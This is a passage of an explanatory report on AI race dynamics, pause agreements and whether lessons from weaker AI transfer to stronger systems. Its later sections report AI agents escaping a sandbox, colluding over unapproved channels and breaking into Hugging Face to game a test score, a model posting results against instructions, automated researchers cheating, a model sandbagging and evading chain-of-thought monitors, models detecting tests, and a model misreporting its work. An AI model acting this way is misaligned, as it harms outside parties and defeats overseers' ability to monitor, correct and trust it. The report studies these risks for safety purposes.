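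### Where the numbers come from

Gan describes the scenario's numbers as judgments, not estimates. Other forecasters put the danger much lower than 75 percent. One group gave a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have found median risks of 5 to 10 percent. In Gan's comparison of starting dates, the overall level of danger doesn't affect which month is best, because the hazard ahead and the hazard of standing still rise or fall together.

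The usefulness of safety research is a more serious uncertainty. In the scenario, a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Gan chose this figure to match the AI Futures Project's judgment that a system of outside risk assessments would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treated that system as equivalent to a year's pause at the start. The calculation can't be evidence that a year's pause would cut the risk to about 40 percent, because Gan built that result into it.

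Bostrom's rates of safety progress are also assumptions, and he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Both models are more useful for working out what someone has to believe to favour a particular date. Anyone who wants a pause now has to believe that today's safety research would still protect people from much stronger systems. Waiting for the finished system makes sense only to someone who believes that building it is fairly safe and that researchers would then learn much faster than they can today.

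## Waiting when rivals do not wait

So far, this report has assumed that whoever decides to wait also controls when the project begins. If several groups can carry it out, a group that waits delays only its own attempt, and a less careful group may finish first. Waiting then delays the project a little, and the people who complete it have done less to make it safe.

### How a race wears down safety

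In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses once how much safety to aim for, where safety is the chance that its AI would not cause a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, so they have no reason to skimp on safety. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

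Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of its closest rival by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Winning this way is worth about s − Δ to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e), where e is enmity. The rival therefore prefers to win whenever s is above Δ/e, so Δ/e is the most safety the leader can choose without losing. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety of 0.5 and runs a 50 percent risk of disaster, despite its lead and its wish to be careful. With a lead of 0.6 and the same enmity, it could take every precaution.

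Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the leader's lead is usually smaller. The table gives the average chance of disaster when e is 1 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

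The race also becomes more dangerous when teams know their positions. Two teams that don't know them stay careful, because each would have to give up a lot of safety to improve its chances slightly. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind has to give up safety to stay in front.

This result depends on the teams choosing only once. They can use what they know about a rival to beat it, but they can't offer to slow down if the rival does too.

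### One optimist is enough

A project can start too early even when nobody is racing and everyone means well. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. If any one of many actors can start a project for everybody, the one that most overestimates its value decides when it begins.

Suppose five countries could each cool the climate, and doing so would be a mistake. Each country studies the question honestly and independently but has a 16 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it should go ahead. The chance that at least one reaches that conclusion is 1 − 0.84^5, or 58 percent. With ten equally careful countries, it is 83 percent.

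Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggested that actors in this position should give weight to the others' views before acting alone. If the five countries went ahead only when at least three of them agreed, the chance of the mistake would fall to about 3 percent. But if they required unanimity, they may wait far too long. With a 16 percent chance that each country wrongly objects, they would reject a worthwhile project 58 percent of the time.

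These figures assume that the countries make independent mistakes. If they all relied on the same faulty climate model, they would tend to be wrong together, and a vote would protect them much less.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the same concern about AI and cites a survey that found 72 programmes working on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries in 2020. Most of them were probably far from success, so the number of actors who could start the project alone was much smaller. That number grows as the technology gets cheaper, so a long wait can make the curse worse.

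### When each would stop if the other did

At Davos in January 2026, a questioner asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said he thought he would. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a technology until they choose to stop for good. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop no later than the point where further progress would not be worth the danger even if the rival had already stopped. If they find out too slowly, both may continue until the disaster happens, although each would have preferred that they stop together.

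The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. If each firm suspects strongly enough that the other is the kind that never stops, the race always ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms might stop immediately or never. Faster detection can even do harm in this case, because each firm is tempted to let the other stop first and watch what happens.

Their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and AI is dangerous only while the best model is ahead of that knowledge. To take an invented example, suppose that a year at full speed raises a firm's profits by 65 percent and lowers its rival's by a third. Safety knowledge advances half as fast as models can, the firms discount future profits at 15 percent a year, and the hazard is constant whenever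 the best model is ahead of safety knowledge.

| Hazard while models are ahead of safety | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 5 percent a year | They race |
| 5 to 25 percent a year | They may race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 25 percent a year | They can keep pace with safety, and racing all the time no longer pays |

Greater danger therefore makes cooperation easier. The worrying case is when the danger is too small to stop the firms from racing but large enough to matter to everyone else. At a hazard of 4 percent a year, the firms would race, and the chance of disaster within 20 years would be 55 percent.

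Firms can also hide their progress until they release a product. In the same example, if the hazard is 6 percent a year, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if each can hide its progress for no more than about six months. At 10 percent, the limit is a little over two years. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who work inside a company and track its unreleased models. This part of their analysis assumes that only released models are dangerous. If an unreleased model could escape, that danger would be a more urgent reason to have evaluators than keeping competitors informed.

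Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that when more firms share the same total resources, they put more of them into speed and less into safety. If the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching the goal has negative expected value for them. Merging firms can sometimes reduce the danger, but it would also leave fewer people in control of the technology.

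There is some experimental evidence that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind that paid more at first. Their choices depended on what their opponent did, their fear of falling behind and how they felt about risk. But each participant's unsafe choices endangered only that participant, so we can infer little from the experiment about how people would act if one player's mistake could ruin both.

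Some advocates of slowing down deny that the race is worth running. Katja Grace argued in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) that people call the situation an arms race without checking whether the winner would be better off. Suppose a country values its own safe victory at 1, its rival's at 0.5 and disaster at 0. If it races, it has a 70 percent chance of finishing first, but the risk of disaster is 40 percent. If it holds back, the rival wins with a 20 percent risk of disaster. Racing is then worth 0.6 × 0.85, or 0.51, and holding back is worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40. If the country valued the rival's safe victory at 0.7 instead, holding back would be slightly better, at 0.56 compared with about 0.55 for racing.

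The argument "if we don't build it, they will" justifies a race only if people also believe that the rival's success would be much worse than their own and that racing adds little danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race, so it may gain less of an advantage than it expects.

### Unused chips and the end of a pause

Another objection to waiting is that companies could rush ahead after a pause, using all the computer chips they had accumulated, as Bostrom feared. The AI Futures Project gives a similar warning about international agreements.

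This can happen only if the stored inputs keep growing during the pause and a shortage of them was what held progress back. Chips could meet both conditions if companies kept buying them to serve customers. Better methods could also accumulate if researchers kept testing ideas with small models. Skilled staff are harder to keep in reserve, because people leave or lose practice, as Lockheed's workers did.

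We can calculate the size of the jump for Gan's scenario, in which AI development takes 18 months at full speed. Suppose a company pauses for the first 12 months and then goes back to dividing its computing power as usual.

| Computing power during the pause | Time to finish after restarting | Overall delay |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| Doubles every 12 months | 14.4 months | 8.4 months |
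| Does not grow | 18 months | 12 months |

If chips accumulate at their usual rate, the company makes up more than half of the lost time. At the restart, research runs twice as fast as it otherwise would, and near the end it runs about 35 percent faster. The catch-up is gradual because four times the computing power only doubles the speed of research in the scenario. If it quadrupled the speed, the company would finish in under nine months.

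Advocates of a pause can reply that the company's models would be weaker than they would have been without one until it catches up, and only equally strong then. Even so, the pause helps only if the extra year of preparation is worth more than having more time later to adjust to each new model.

They can also reply that governments could limit the stored inputs. An agreement could cover chip production as well as training, and companies might order fewer chips anyway if they couldn't use them to build better models. Regulators could also limit the share of computing power that goes into research after the restart. In the scenario, a company that restarts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to develop at the original speed. It could use the rest for safety research, so stored chips are dangerous only if people use them to speed up development.

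### Two promises a leader may be unable to keep

A leading developer that wants to be careful may have to promise both to keep the danger below a ceiling and to finish before a rival overtakes it. Gan asked when anyone can guarantee both. In the scenario, the combined hazard for three leading companies may not exceed 0.0492 a month, and no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late.

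Without any safety research, the hazard of keeping the final model in use would be about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research would have to halve that hazard about 5.8 times to bring it down to the ceiling. At the productivity Gan assumes, this would take at least 17.2 months for a company that put all its computing power into safety. The company has 30 months, the usual 18 plus 12 of permitted delay. If safety research were less than 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes, no rule could both keep the hazard within the ceiling and limit the delay to 12 months.

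A productivity of 0.57 may still be too low, because the company also has to develop the AI. Gan shows that one plan works if productivity is at least 0.69. Under this plan, the company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety, then follows its original development path with an eighth of its computing power and uses the rest for safety research. Customers would get no service for 30 months, which few companies would accept unless a government made them. Nobody knows whether another plan would work for productivities between 0.57 and 0.69.

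The same formulas show how much harder this is for a leader with less time to spare.

| Delay the leader can afford | No rule works if productivity is below | Learning first works from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 6 months | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| 3 months | 0.82 | 1.11 |

With only three months to spare, even this plan fails unless safety research is 11 percent more productive than Gan assumes. Nobody has measured that productivity, so such a leader can't guarantee that it will keep both promises. It could accept a higher ceiling or risk losing its lead.

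The leading company could also do more safety work without slowing down. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), the company takes computing power from its customers instead of from the development of new models. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the period, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. If the chance started at 25 percent, it would fall to 14 percent. That is a large improvement for a leader that can't wait at all, but the remaining risk is very high.

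However, a short lead may allow a longer wait than it seems to. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a follower six months behind that gets 81 percent of its early progress by copying the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would rely more on its own research and catch up in 4.4 months.

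### What an agreement has to supply

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development. In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that slower progress could allow an extra year or two for safety research and testing. Fudenberg and Koh report that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already ahead.

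Company leaders' support is useful evidence that they see a common interest, but they had said much the same at Davos and had not stopped development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, and that there is little evidence so far of how well these work in the long run. The letter's request for tools addresses the harder problem of how each side could know that the other had slowed down.

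In Gan's results for two countries, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both race, 29 percent if only the leader pauses for 12 months, and 27 percent if both do. An agreement therefore adds little in the first year, but it lets the leader keep waiting after that. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the chance to 7 percent if the first country to finish can end the danger everywhere. If each country's AI stays dangerous until that country finishes its own development, the chance with the same pause is 79 percent. A country that finishes safely would then still need its rival to be safe, which is a strong reason to share safety research.

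Both countries would be tempted to cheat, so they would need inspectors to audit data centres and count chips. Gan calculates that at the start a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time would be enough to deter cheating, because getting caught would restart a race that both sides want to avoid. That is a modest requirement, but at that detection rate a country that cheated anyway would have about a two in three chance of not being caught in time.

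Inspection has to improve as the pause goes on, because the growing supply of chips lets a cheat catch up faster. Catching up takes 8.6 months after a one-year pause and 5.7 months after a two-year pause. In Gan's example, adequate inspection becomes too expensive for a voluntary agreement after 18.9 months. If inspection cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if inspection cost twice as much, the agreement could never begin. The year or two that Amodei hopes for is therefore near the limit. The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause from 2035 to 2040, which would far exceed that limit unless the agreement also restrained chip production or inspection became much cheaper.

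Nobody has measured the values that Gan assigns to survival and to winning, so these dates are only illustrations. Gan also counts only the money spent on inspection. But a government may refuse inspectors because they could learn military or commercial secrets, and cheaper equipment would not remove that objection.

The two sides would also need the same test of readiness and a judge they both accept. If each country decided for itself when AI was safe enough, the unilateralist's curse would apply, and the more optimistic country would restart first. Its rival would then have to either follow before it thought AI was safe enough or fall behind.

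A common restart date limits how much a country can gain by cheating. After one year in Gan's scenario, a country that cheats needs 8.6 months to overtake the leader. If the pause must end or be renewed every six months, the leader can restart before it is overtaken, even if it hasn't detected the cheating. After two years, overtaking the leader takes slightly less than six months, so a six-month interval is too long.

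Frequent restart dates bring back the danger of starting before anyone is ready. The countries could renew the pause whenever the project failed the safety test, but only after inspectors confirmed that neither side had cheated. A leader that renewed without this check would lose the protection of the restart date. The countries would also have to agree on how fast each could go after restarting. Otherwise both would have a reason to stockpile chips during the pause and use them all on the day it ended.

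## Whether experience with weaker AI systems prepares people for stronger ones

Developers who agreed on a restart date would still have to decide whether the next AI system was safe enough to build. Nearly everything they know about AI safety comes from weaker systems, so the decision depends on how well that experience applies to stronger ones. Some leading developers regard this experience as the best preparation available. Their critics expect it to be inadequate for the first system strong enough to overpower its makers.

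### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It first released a small version with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. It released larger versions in May and August and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. This was an early case of staged deployment, in which each step of a release depends on what the developer learned from the previous one.

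OpenAI learned from the stages. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible GPT-2's text was, and the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest. By November OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse. But two graduate students had built their own copy of the full version in August, so OpenAI could not have held the technology back much longer. And because GPT-2 proved fairly harmless, its release provides little evidence of how well stages would reveal a serious danger.

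OpenAI later called its approach iterative deployment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that a gradual transition would give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand AI and adapt to it. Developers would learn how their systems fail in ordinary use, and everyone else would work out what rules they wanted, while the systems were still weak enough that mistakes would be small.

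OpenAI's reason for going in steps has changed since 2019. *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (2025) explains that the company used to expect human-level AI to arrive in a sudden leap, and had treated GPT-2 with extra caution as practice for that moment. The company had since come to expect a series of steadily more useful systems, and concluded that people should make each one safe by learning from the one before. Its policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), adds that the company shares its lessons so that society can make informed choices.

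Society may not be free to act on what it learns. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that competition would push companies to remove the restrictions meant to keep people in control. A country might learn from weak AI agents that a human should approve every important action, but its firms might then lose business to competitors that skip the approval.

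OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the company's best example of learning from limited use. OpenAI let some employees use a model that could work on one problem for a very long time. The model sometimes worked around restrictions, and once it posted results on a public website although its instructions were to share them only inside the company. OpenAI's tests had missed this behaviour because they used shorter tasks. The company withdrew the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can halt the work. It then restored limited access.

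This supports a modest form of the practice argument, since the failures appeared only when people used the model for real work. It also shows that such use can be small in scale. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour when OpenAI replayed a small set of the original cases, but safeguards designed around known failures ought to do well on those failures.

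OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated computer environments, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. In 2019 every stage was a publication, but now the first two come before any outsider can use the model, because a capable model can do harm while its developers are still training and testing it.

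### The argument from a single critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that no amount of this experience will be enough. Their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) runs roughly as follows:

1. If AI keeps improving, developers will at some point run a system that could defeat humanity if it tried.
2. Their safety methods have to work on that system the first time, because a failure would kill the people who might have corrected it.
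3. Developers can test their methods beforehand only on systems that could not have won, and the new system will differ from all of these in important ways.
4. Methods often fail when conditions change, and nobody understands modern AI well enough to predict which methods would survive this change.
5. The methods will therefore probably fail when everything depends on them.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. A system too weak to defeat its makers has good reason to cooperate whatever its goals, because they would retrain it or switch it off if it rebelled, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of how it would behave if it could win. Developers can't safely test this by giving it a real chance of winning, and it might recognise a fake one.

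Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test the parts on the ground but can't reach the probe to repair it after launch, and skilled teams have lost probes to small mistakes. But many probes have succeeded on their first flight, so the comparison does not show that first attempts always fail. It fits their fourth premise better, since probe builders understand the physics of spaceflight far better than anyone understands what happens inside a large AI model.

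Paul Christiano, who once led research at OpenAI on making models behave as people intend, answered an earlier version of the argument in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that people have to get the first critical try right, but argues that they can learn from experiments and failures before it. Researchers can produce small versions of the feared failures in a laboratory, test remedies and discard the ones that don't work, as they do in other sciences. In his view, having only one critical try makes the problem much harder for institutions than for scientists, because nothing forces a developer to solve it before going ahead.

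Christiano also expects gradual change. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) he defined a slow takeoff as one where the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If that happens, people will live for years with AI that is powerful enough to transform research but not to defeat everyone. They will then have slightly weaker systems to help them deal with the first truly dangerous one.

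Clara Collier made a related objection in *More Was Possible*, her 2025 review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*. She thought the argument depended on a sudden jump in AI ability, and that Yudkowsky and Soares hardly defended this assumption. William MacAskill made the same criticism. Max Harms, a researcher at the same institute as Yudkowsky and Soares, replied that there is a critical try however smoothly AI improves, because some system will be the first that could win against humanity.

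Harms is right that small steps don't eliminate the critical try, but they can make the system in that try much more like those already tested. In a hypothetical example, a safety method works on today's systems but has a 50 percent chance of failing if developers jump straight to the strongest system they want. If they get there in ten equal steps, the chance of failure is about 7 percent at each step, since 0.933^10 is about 0.5. Whenever the method fails on a system too weak to defeat humanity, developers can repair it, provided they notice the failure.

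If only the tenth system could defeat them, going in steps cuts their risk from 50 percent to 7 percent. If every system from the sixth onwards could, the method has to work five times in a row, and the risk is 29 percent. Gradual progress therefore protects people much better before systems reach the dangerous level than after. Christiano could reply that a safe sixth system would help them with the seventh, so the later steps could be less risky than the earlier ones. That reply depends on their being able to tell that the sixth system is safe.

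### What OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. They got out of it, coordinated through an unapproved channel, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes much of this to the agents cheating to get a better score.

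OpenAI learned some specific and useful lessons. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in the test, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the problems that the agents discussed with one another. The agents had no acceptable way to give up, so they tried more and more dangerous things. OpenAI now trains its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task looks impossible. It also learned that agents could talk one another out of their objections. One agent noted that it had no permission to attack an outside company, then carried on after another told it to go ahead, but others refused to take part.

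OpenAI could hardly have found these problems in a model that worked alone on short tasks, so the incident is evidence for learning by doing. But the company had already learned other lessons and failed to apply them. It didn't run the test with the protections it uses on models released to customers, and later found that those protections cut the models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also already used monitors that read a model's reasoning, and these would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if it had switched them on for the test.

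People at OpenAI also saw the problem early without understanding it. One team noticed the unapproved messages and internet access in late May. In early July security staff rebuilt a system that the agents had overloaded. The rebuild happened to delete the messages, and the tests resumed. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring led OpenAI to investigate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, the same day it published its account of how well it had learned from the long-running model.

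The agents therefore harmed an outside company, which had never agreed to take part in the experiment, before OpenAI learned its lesson. The damage was limited. The agents took some private data, and OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. But OpenAI's containment had failed, and the damage was limited partly because the agents' goal was a better test score. Agents with the same access and a more destructive goal could have done much more damage.

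Outsiders can check only part of OpenAI's account. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The analysis therefore leaves out May and June, when OpenAI missed the earliest signs.

The company made its test environments more isolated and extended its monitoring. Staff are now supposed to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the extra computing power at roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models use. Committing that much computing power shows that the company is taking the lesson seriously.

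In September another research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI contained the incident and then had teams of its own agents attack its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped from isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the internet, though it found no easy way for them to do so without its monitors noticing. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before resuming training on 1 October.

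The second incident was much smaller than the first, which is consistent with OpenAI having learned from the first. But two incidents are too few to establish a trend, and any unnoticed escapes would be missing from the count. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood had found further weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By late October, OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

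### Safety cases before training

On 28 September OpenAI proposed a stricter rule for reinforcement learning, the stage that had gone wrong. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any such training of their most advanced models. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Builders of aircraft and nuclear power stations already use safety cases.

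The guidelines would have developers keep records that agents can't alter, attack their own test environments to find gaps, and measure how often models recognise that they are in a test. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that several senior managers would each have a veto over a training run. A run would also pause automatically if nobody answered a serious alert in time.

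This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead and gives each decision a named judge. But all the judges work for the company, which may gain a great deal from the training run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not apply when employees or customers use the finished model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new and unexpected behaviour can emerge at each level of ability.

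A safety case also has the problem Yudkowsky and Soares describe, since its evidence has to come from systems already tested. But developers can be required to explain in it why they expect that evidence to hold for the next system. Critics could then challenge a stated assumption, which is easier than disputing a general feeling of confidence.

### Weaker AI as a safety researcher

Christiano's hope that AI will help with safety research now has some experimental support. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Anthropic's model Claude try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Claude read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a model, measured the result and started again. A monitoring agent vetted each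 method before Claude could run it.

The measure of success was the share of the safety gap that Claude closed, where the gap is the distance between a model's starting score and a perfect one. Raising a score from 60 to 90 out of 100, for example, would close 75 percent of the gap. Claude made progress on all ten failures, closing between 26 and 96 percent of the gap. Its best methods also worked on tests it had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those it had used.

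On deception, Claude closed 85 percent of the gap on average, compared with 20 percent for six experienced human researchers. Anthropic acknowledges in its August 2026 summary that the comparison is unfair to the humans. The researchers had up to eight hours and no chance to test a proposal and improve it, while Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. Claude's best method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal, a much smaller lead than the averages suggest.

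In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its usual safety training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 methods, and the best closed 65 percent of the gap. Anthropic's much larger training process had closed 72 percent in the released model. This is direct evidence that people can use one generation of AI to make the next one safer, at least when the next one is only moderately more capable.

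Researchers already knew how to measure the ten failures. A system that planned to behave well until it could win might get a perfect score on every test, so Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of these results and keep their conclusion. Anthropic also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

The AI researchers also sometimes tried to cheat. A monitor found attempts in 39 of about 1,600 records of their work, or 2.4 percent. Anthropic thinks it caught most of them because Claude's intention to cheat still tends to appear in its written reasoning. It warns that this may not be true of future models, which would make it harder to tell whether AI had solved a safety problem or only appeared to.

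### Safety tools that work less well on newer models

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text, known as the chain of thought, for signs of bad intentions. In March 2026 OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. The finding was reassuring because a model that can't control what it writes while it reasons can't easily keep a plan out of the text.

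This reassurance from weaker models had lost some of its value by September, about six months later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to do badly on a test on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. It could also sometimes evade them while carrying out certain kinds of sabotage. These results came mostly from tests in which people instructed the model to hide, and OpenAI saw no sign that Astra concealed messages inside ordinary text.

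OpenAI also found that Astra behaved better than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. The number of flags depends both on how often a model misbehaves and on how much of the misbehaviour the monitors catch. The result would be the same if both models misbehaved equally often but the monitors caught 90 percent of Sol's misbehaviour and only 45 percent of Astra's. There is no evidence that detection fell that far, and Astra also behaved better in other tests. But as monitoring gets harder, a low count of violations becomes weaker evidence of safety.

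Other companies may make models' reasoning even harder to read. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped Transformer, a design that passes its work through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that competitors might extend the design until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged OpenAI to seek an industry standard that would keep reasoning readable.

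Models are also getting better at recognising tests, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability by mixing records of tests with records of ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model would rank the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. A model that can recognise tests could behave well only when it believes someone is checking.

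Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new system is dangerous, and that a dangerous system fails each test half the time unless it can recognise tests, in which case it passes them all. If dangerous systems can't recognise tests, ten passes in a row would lower the estimated chance of danger to about 0.02 percent. If there is a 10 percent chance that a dangerous system can recognise them, ten passes would lower the estimate only to about 2.5 percent, and if that chance is 50 percent, only to about 11 percent. More tests of the same kind would hardly help, because the remaining danger comes from systems that would pass them all.

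These changes weaken OpenAI's original case for releasing AI in stages, which assumed that the stakes would be low while people learned. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the Critical level of cyber ability, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. People are now learning from systems that could do serious harm, and the tools for monitoring them catch less than they used to.

### Whether developers stop when the evidence is bad

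Staged deployment protects people only if a bad result can halt the next stage. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a way to ensure this, in which developers promise to have specific protections in place if a model reaches a specific dangerous ability, and to delay the model if they are not ready. For example, a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction would need safeguards that ordinary users could not easily get around. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published detailed policies of this kind by 2024.

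In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes sense if a careful developer would only hand the lead to a careless one by pausing. But it also means that evidence of danger is no longer enough to trigger a pause, even in a close race, when a developer is most likely to need one.

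Developers have nevertheless held several things back since then.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its newest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| August | Anthropic | Its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
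| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled |
| November | Anthropic | The first phase of training for its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's August pause followed the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence of Astra's cyber abilities. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began to release Astra on 3 September. Anthropic described its own August pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These companies do stop when something goes wrong, at least for a few weeks, but they decide for themselves when to start again.

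OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after a bad test result, before the model had caused any public incident. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to go beyond its instructions without asking. Developing AI in stages is supposed to allow this kind of correction. But the decision was fairly easy, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, customers would not have liked a less honest version of it, and OpenAI hopes to build later models on the same base. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business. It would be much harder to cancel a model that was both dangerous and very profitable.

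Anthropic's decision to delay training is unusual because no incident prompted it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei announced the delay in a sequel to his September essay on slowing down. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei says that the company wanted better protection against theft of the model and better evidence that it would behave as intended. Training would start in January instead of November. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by then, that smaller research projects would continue, and that more than 100 employees were moving to safety and related work.

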